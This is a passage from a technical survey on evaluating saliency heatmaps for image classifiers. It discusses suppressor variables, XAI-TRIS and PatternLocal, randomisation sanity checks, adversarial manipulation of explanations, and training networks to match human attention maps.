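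ARCC's lead on the shapes may have little to do with the network. Many of the shapes are small, so a heatmap with a faint glow over the background has a much lower cosine similarity, and ARCC's compactness term penalises the same glow. In one example from the paper, raising every value of a heatmap to the power of 1/8 brightens the faint areas without changing the order of the pixels. ROAD stays at 0.71, while ARCC falls from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC and cosine similarity both reward compact heatmaps to some extent, and ARCC's lead disappears when the reference measure is based on removing parts.

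The design depends on the assumption that the networks use the shapes, which is reasonable because the backgrounds are uninformative and the networks are about 99% accurate. But a network may not use the *whole* shape, since one corner is enough to tell a square from a circle. Domeniconi and colleagues also admit that the images lack the variety of natural scenes, where they expect backgrounds to be informative.

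They go further and call it "definitely an error" for a heatmap to include the background, because the background doesn't predict the class. That conclusion is too strong, because a network can rely on a pixel that is useless for predicting the class by itself.

### Suppressor variables

Such a pixel is called a suppressor variable. Let $y$ be the quantity to predict and $d$ some unrelated noise, such as the brightness of the lighting. The model receives two pixels:

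$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $y$ exactly. On its own, $x_2$ doesn't help predict $y$ because it contains only noise, but the model depends on it. If $y$ and $d$ have the same variance, $x_1$ alone accounts for half of the variance in $y$, and adding $x_2$ accounts for the rest. A network could similarly use a patch of background to work out the lighting and subtract it from the object.

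For an input with $y = 1$ and $d = -3$, the features are $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = -3$. With zero as the baseline, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of −2 and $x_2$ a score of 3, which add up to the output of 1. These scores are right about the model, since setting $x_1$ to zero raises the output from 1 to 3, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by a larger amount, from 1 to −2.

A mask based on statistical association has a 1 for $x_1$, which is related to $y$, and a 0 for $x_2$, which isn't. The heatmap ranks the pixels in the opposite order, so its mask AUC is 0 and its mask correlation is −1. These are the worst possible scores, even though the heatmap is faithful.

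#### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built the *XAI-TRIS* benchmark around this problem. Its images contain Tetris-like shapes partly obscured by noise, and the mask marks the shapes. In one version, the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. In another, it is smooth, so the noise next to a shape resembles the noise on top of it, and a network can use the neighbouring background to remove noise from the shape. They found that popular explainers often failed to do significantly better than random maps or edge detectors, and gave importance to pixels with no statistical relationship to the class.

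With independent noise, the background contains no information the network can use, so brightness there is an error by any standard. If the noise is smooth, the same brightness could be the explainer's mistake or could correctly show that the network uses the background, and the mask can't be used to tell which.

#### Should a heatmap show suppressors?

Haufe, Wilming and co-authors have argued for years that it should not. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a medical example. A model predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain, and improves its prediction by using a signal from an unaffected region to cancel noise. A typical explainer highlights both regions. A doctor is then likely to conclude that something is wrong with the healthy region, and might even treat it.

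They argue more generally that many uses of explanations, such as checking data or suggesting an intervention, depend on the highlighted features containing information about the target. Neither faithfulness to the model nor the other usual criteria guarantee this. So they want an important feature to be at least statistically dependent on the target.

The opposing case rests on the purpose of an explanation, which Hesse and colleagues describe as approximating the model's own causal structure. One can estimate that structure by intervening on the input. Domeniconi and colleagues likewise hold that a heatmap should reflect the model and not its user's expectations. By this standard, leaving out $x_2$ is a serious omission. If the sensor behind $x_2$ fails and returns zero, the output becomes $y + d$, and half of its variance is noise. An engineer whose heatmap showed only $x_1$ would not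 know about this risk.

The doctor's mistake comes from reading "the model uses this region" as "this region is diseased". A heatmap that leaves the region out prevents the mistake but also conceals how the model works. That may be acceptable for someone who wants to know where a disease shows up in the brain, but not for someone who has to decide whether to trust the model next month. A mask based on association can't show that an explainer is unfaithful, so a benchmark that uses one should report its "false positives" as pixels unrelated to the class, which the model may still use.

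#### Removing the suppressors

For linear models there is a simple way to take suppressors out, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for brain imaging. Instead of reading off the model's weights, one measures how each input varies with the model's output $\hat y$:

$$a_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, \hat y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}.$$

In the example the output equals $y$, so $x_1$ gets an importance of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0, as intended.

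But a cruder model might output $x_1$ and not use $x_2$ at all. Its output and $x_2$ both contain the noise $d$, so if $y$ and $d$ have equal variance, the formula gives $x_2$ an importance of 0.5, even though it gives $x_2$ zero importance when the model relies on it. The 0.5 is also wrong as a measure of association, since $x_2$ is still unrelated to $y$. The formula works as intended only when the model has removed the noise from its output.

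Gjølbye and colleagues extend this idea to neural networks with PatternLocal. It first runs a standard explainer such as LIME, which hides random regions of a picture, records the network's outputs and fits a linear model to them. PatternLocal then applies the linear model to the training images and measures how each pixel or region varies with the linear model's output, giving more weight to images that resemble the picture. They use that output instead of the true label because, they say, using the label would explain the task and not the model.

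They also prove, for a small non-linear example with three inputs, that the method gives the suppressor an importance of exactly zero. But the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, while the method gives extra weight to similar images. If only very similar images counted, they would scatter about equally in every direction around the image being explained, and the formula would return the weights of the linear model, including the one on the suppressor. So the result holds when the neighbourhood is wide and holds less well as it narrows. In their simulation, the suppressor's importance was close to zero.

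On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explainers in two non-linear tasks, except when shifted shapes appeared in smooth noise. In one task, the model classifies whether two shapes have the same sign or opposite signs, and in the other, it identifies which of two shapes is present after a random shift and rotation. For the shifted shapes in smooth noise, simple edge filters matched or beat PatternLocal, probably because the shapes have sharp outlines.

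Gjølbye and colleagues also gradually replaced independent noise with smooth noise in the task with two signs. The other explainers got steadily worse, while PatternLocal's performance stayed about the same. This fits their view that suppressors cause the false positives, but the same thing would happen if the network increasingly used the background and the other explainers correctly showed it. Suppressors can't fully explain PatternLocal's advantage, because in their example heatmaps the improvement is clearest with independent noise, where there are no suppressors. Some of the gain may come from averaging over many training images.

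The results on more realistic pictures are weaker. These pictures were brain scans with artificial lesions added, and the network had to tell round lesions from irregular ones. The researchers divided each scan into small regions and scored the heatmaps in two ways. Earth mover's distance is how far the heatmap's brightness would have to move to match the mask, as a share of the largest possible distance. The other score is the share of brightness that lies outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

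| Explainer | Distance, whole heatmap | Distance, only values above 0.9 | Share off the lesions, whole heatmap | Share off the lesions, only values above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Edge filter (Sobel) | 0.137 | 0.276 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

On whole heatmaps, PatternLocal barely improves on LIME and does worse than an edge filter. It has the best distance only when everything below 0.9 is thrown away, and even then it merely equals what integrated gradients achieves without a threshold. Gjølbye and colleagues defend the threshold on the grounds that people look only at the most important regions. That is sensible, but they report just one threshold, and at that threshold integrated gradients still has a smaller share of its brightness off the lesions. (Its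 results vary enormously from scan to scan, so its few brightest pixels are sometimes all on a lesion and sometimes all off.)

They also tuned the explainers on a separate set of images so that the heatmaps matched the masks as closely as possible. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several of the others had none. Real photographs would have no masks to tune against.

Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that PatternLocal also has difficulty with natural images. It compares the same location across many training images, so those images need to line up. In brain scans taken from a standard angle, a given position usually shows the same tissue. In ordinary photographs, it might show a face in one and the sea in another, so the relationship between what appears there and the output may mean very little.

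## Experiments that change the model or the heatmap

Most networks in use have no planted triggers or cut connections, but anyone with access to the weights can damage a network and check whether its heatmaps change. If a heatmap describes what the network learned, it should change when the damage erases that learning. Other experiments change the heatmap while keeping the network's answers nearly the same. In a third group, researchers train the network until its heatmap agrees with human attention, then test whether its answers improve.

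### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps from before and after. They started at the layer nearest the output and worked toward the input, randomizing all of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. One of their similarity measures was Spearman's correlation between two heatmaps, rather than between a heatmap and a mask.

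Heatmaps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even after every weight was random. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95% of the labels. These networks could only guess on new images, but guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit in an image of a handwritten zero.

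The verdict on integrated gradients depends on how one treats the sign. The correlation between signed heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation between absolute values stayed high. The reason is the factor $x - x'$, which multiplies the gradient by the picture itself. Suppose a share $z$ of the pixels is black, and two networks have completely unrelated gradients. With a black baseline, both heatmaps are exactly zero on the black pixels. If the absolute values on the other pixels are in unrelated orders, the correlation between the two heatmaps is

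$$\rho_{\text{abs}} = \frac{3z}{1+z+z^2}.$$

For a digit on a background that fills 80% of the picture, this comes to 0.98, even though the networks have nothing in common. The signed correlation is 0 if positive and negative scores are equally likely. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the test if the signs are kept. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a graph-based model of the Earth system, compares heatmaps by Pearson's correlation out of a similar concern. Its reason is that most of its scores are almost zero and would inflate Spearman's correlation.

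### Why a random network can outline the object

Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network to explain why heatmaps can resemble the output of an edge detector. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive result. In a flat area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of positive results and therefore the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the heatmap even if the filter is random.

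Objects tend to have more edges and texture than their backgrounds, so an explainer that mostly traces edges can score above chance against the masks for any network, including one that has learned nothing.

In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognise plant diseases from photographs of leaves. They compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture.

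| Score | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel on a lesion (chance is 0.156) | 0.320 | 0.616 |
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.393 | 0.294 |
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.783 | 0.759 |
| Correlation with the original map, final classifier random | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| The same, last feature block also random | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| The same, four more blocks random | 0.291 | 0.321 |
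| The same, whole network random | 0.177 | 0.256 |

SmoothGrad finds lesions almost twice as often, but its heatmaps barely change when the classifier is random. Saini and Manikandan conclude that it partly fails the check and that its lesion score should be read with this in mind, since lesions have strong contrast, which would attract an explainer driven by the image. Their masks make this problem worse because they are a simple function of the picture's colours. No expert outlined the lesions, so Saini and Manikandan marked every leaf pixel whose hue lies outside the range of healthy leaves.

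However, the correlation drops from 0.81 to 0.32 once the middle of the network is random too. SmoothGrad evidently depends on features the network learned there, even if it says little about how the last layer combines them. The most useful missing number is the lesion score of heatmaps from the *randomised* network. If it stayed near 0.6, the 0.616 would be no evidence about the trained classifier. (The randomisation figures also come from only 40 pictures, all of apple leaves.)

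*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task can determine which saliency methods fail a sanity check. Yona and Greenfeld built pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, and gave visibly different maps for a random network. When a picture contains only one object, there is little else to highlight, so a trained network and a random one can easily produce similar maps.

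### The objection that noise passes best

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that explainers should not be ranked by how much their heatmaps change in the randomisation check. They blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on this test than simple gradients and integrated gradients, although they do worse on the randomisation check.

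Their first explanation is noise. If a heatmap is random noise, drawn afresh each time, the correlation between the maps from before and after the change is about zero. That is the best possible score among explainers whose two maps are not negatively correlated, because a correlation that can't be negative is smallest at zero. Binder and colleagues prove this for Spearman's correlation and for SSIM, a common measure of the similarity of two pictures. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, so they may pass the test partly for that reason.

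A rough model shows how much noise lowers the correlation. Let $r$ be the correlation between two heatmaps that should be identical, such as those from the same network on two imperceptibly different photographs, and let $c$ be the correlation between the trained and randomised maps if both were free of noise. If the noise in each map is independent, the measured correlation is about $r \times c$. An explainer with $r = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$ scores 0.09, so it looks more sensitive to the weights than a noise-free one with $c = 0.4$, which scores 0.40, even though its underlying maps change less. Reporting $r$ next to the score would show how much noise contributed to it.

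The second explanation is that a faithful heatmap shouldn't change completely. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so the grass should stay dark in the heatmap. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry information around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals.

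Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when the layers above them are randomised. Suppose a neuron has two equally large groups of inputs, one at least ten times as active as the other, and its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. By their theorem, if the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. So a region that strongly activates the trained lower layers will usually still matter to the randomised network, and a faithful heatmap will still mark it.

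Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should depend on the weights. They recommend the check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomising the weights changes the heatmap, and advise against using it to choose between explainers that pass. They also concede that blurring regions is an imperfect standard.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), by Hedström, Weber and colleagues, is the most direct later response to this problem and proposes two fixes. One averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, to reduce noise in the heatmaps. The other replaces the comparison with a measure of how much more complex the heatmaps become when the whole network is randomized. A heatmap that was already mostly noise can't become much more complex, so noisy heatmaps no longer get the best scores. The revised tests still check only whether the explainer responds to the weights, not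 whether it ranks the pixels correctly.

### The same check on newer networks

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 repeat the check on vision transformers, and the result often depends as much on the similarity measure as on the explainer. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which builds a heatmap into a small transformer, compares its maps before and after randomising all weights. The maps have a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their rank correlation over patches is negative, and the brightest tenth of patches overlaps by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Almost any two smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity, so the rank correlation is more informative here. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also reports low rank correlations for its interpretable transformer, with somewhat higher Pearson correlations.

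In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) scored heatmaps against masks and also tested whether the heatmaps changed when model weights were reset. Resetting ten randomly chosen layers caused moderate to large changes in the heatmaps of ResNets, DenseNets and two transformers. For four of five explainers, the heatmaps of ViT-B/16 changed more than those of the larger ViT-L/16. This difference is weak evidence about the explainers, because it may only reflect that ten layers are a smaller part of the larger network.

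On the pet photographs used for this check, however, integrated gradients placed only 33% to 36% of its top-ranked pixels on the animal (the relevance rank accuracy). A random map would score about 30%, because the animal fills that much of the average picture. So a heatmap can respond to the weights and still be almost useless for finding the object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such explainers, therefore calls randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient.

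Conversely, randomising a model's weights can distinguish heatmaps that score the same against ground-truth boxes. In the video study with hand and object boxes, integrated gradients only tied with the model-blind centre map on the pointing score. After Trędowicz and colleagues randomised all the weights of the video classifier, the new integrated-gradients maps had an absolute correlation of only 0.01 with the old ones, while the centre map did not change.

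The randomisation test did not identify the most faithful explainer. MambaLRP, a form of relevance propagation, had a correlation of 0.05 after randomisation, which the test counts as slightly worse than integrated gradients. But the gap between its insertion and deletion AUC, with patches ranked within each frame, was 0.45, against 0.21 for integrated gradients. The study's random control also illustrates the noise problem. Its correlation is 1.00 only because Trędowicz and colleagues reuse the same random map. A new map each time would score about 0, as good as any real explainer.

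None of these newer studies randomises a vision-language model, so they don't establish how the check behaves on models that answer in text.

### Moving the heatmap by changing the picture

A heatmap can also change while the network stays the same. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) searched for changes to a photograph, too small for a person to notice, that would leave the network's output almost unchanged but make the heatmap resemble a picture of their choice. In their best-known example, the heatmap for a photograph of a dog spells out a sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated. The attack worked on all six explainers they tried, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

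The mask correlation will rise towards its maximum if the chosen target is the object's mask, and fall below zero if it is the background. The network, the mask and the network's answer are the same in both cases, and the two photographs are practically indistinguishable.

Such a heatmap correctly shows the gradient at the altered photograph, but that gradient describes only the effect of extremely small changes. A reader usually wants to know about larger ones, such as covering the dog's head. Covering the head would presumably have much the same effect in both photographs, so two very different rankings can't both predict that effect well.

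Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. The pictures that receive the same output from the network form a surface in the space of possible pictures, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot but leaves the output the same. Networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, produce surfaces with sharp creases. Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing each crease with a smooth curve when computing the heatmap and keeping the original network for predictions. This made the heatmaps much harder to manipulate, but the heatmap then describes a smoothed version of the network, which may differ from the one in use.

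### Moving the heatmap by changing the network

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) continued training three ImageNet classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) without altering the photographs. They added a penalty on the heatmap to the usual training objective. In one version, the heatmaps moved to the border of the picture, whatever it showed. In another, the heatmaps for two classes swapped places, so the map for "fire truck" marked an elephant in the same picture. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, and the effect carried over to new photographs and often to explanation methods that the training hadn't targeted.

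Suppose an object fills the middle fifth of a picture, and the heatmap is 1 on a border covering a quarter of the picture and 0 elsewhere. The correlation between the heatmap and the object's mask is −0.29. Taken at face value, this would suggest that the network does not use the object and has learned a shortcut at the border.

Heo and colleagues tested whether a manipulated DenseNet121 still used the same evidence by removing pixels from its input images. Removing pixels in the order given by the original network's heatmap hurt the prediction about as much as it had before the manipulation. Removing them in the order given by the new heatmap hurt it less than removing them at random. The network therefore still used roughly the same evidence, even though its heatmap had changed.

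The opposite manipulation is more worrying for anyone who relies on mask scores. A developer whose network recognises horses by a copyright tag could, in principle, train its heatmaps to sit on the horse. The mask correlation would then improve while the shortcut remained. This doesn't require bad intentions, because any training penalty that rewards well-placed heatmaps leaves the same route open. (The brain-scan networks trained with the CGC penalty had better placed heatmaps without a detectable gain in faithfulness.)

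*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), by Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, explains why heatmaps can change so much while a model's outputs on real images stay the same. Real photographs occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. Suppose two pixels always have equal values in real images. The functions $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $11x_1 - 9x_2$ then give the same output on every real image, but their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (11, −9). If only the first pixel lies in the mask, these heatmaps range from matching the mask's ranking perfectly to reversing it.

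Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along directions in which real images vary. In this example the two pixels can only change together, so all three gradients become (1, 1). For photographs, those directions have to be estimated from data, and the defence depends on how accurate the estimate is. The defence also hides a real difference between the three functions, which would matter if a faulty camera changed one pixel without the other.

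These attacks used convolutional classifiers, so their success rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to transformers. The argument about unused directions is more general because it depends on the data, not the model's architecture.

### Training a model to look where people look

Agreement with human attention can also be a training target. In *Taking a HINT* (2019), Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues trained a network that answers questions about photographs by weighing detected regions. They computed each region's importance from gradients, ranked the regions, and penalised the network whenever it ordered a pair of regions differently from people. The human rankings came from VQA-HAT, the collection of pictures that people sharpened with a mouse, and covered only about 6% of the training data.

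They tested the network on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. A network that has only learned that most answers about sport are "tennis" will therefore do badly. Accuracy rose from about 40% to about 47%. The natural interpretation is that the network answered more accurately because it learned to use the relevant parts of the image.

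Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, tested that interpretation by changing the human maps. In one version they trained the network to favour regions that people had found irrelevant, and in others they used random scores. Accuracy was about 48% every time, practically the same as with the unaltered maps. A simple penalty that used no maps gave about the same accuracy.

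If the gains had come from closer agreement with people, training on irrelevant regions should have removed them. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training works as regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training answers too closely. Accuracy on the training data fell, as this explanation predicts.

VQA-CP makes such gains easy to obtain. Suppose 80% of the answers to some yes/no questions are "yes" in training, and 80% are "no" in the test. A network that always answers "yes" scores 20% on the test, while one that answers at random scores 50%. Anything that weakens the bias towards "yes" therefore improves the score, even if the network doesn't use the image at all. Most of the improvement in *Taking a HINT* came from yes/no questions.

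So a higher rank correlation and better answers can appear together after the same training without one causing the other. To support the causal claim, a study needs a control group trained on shuffled or irrelevant maps, and the group trained on the proper maps has to outperform it. The result establishes only that these particular gains didn't need human attention, which could still be useful as a training signal.

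*VisFIS* (2022), by Ying, Hase and Bansal, reports gains that are harder to explain away. It trains the network to match human maps and also trains it on altered pictures. The network has to answer correctly from the important regions alone, become uncertain when they are missing, and keep its answer when unimportant regions change. This training improved accuracy on test questions both like and unlike the training data. Ying and colleagues also found that answers were more accurate when the heatmap was both plausible and faithful, but not when it was only plausible.
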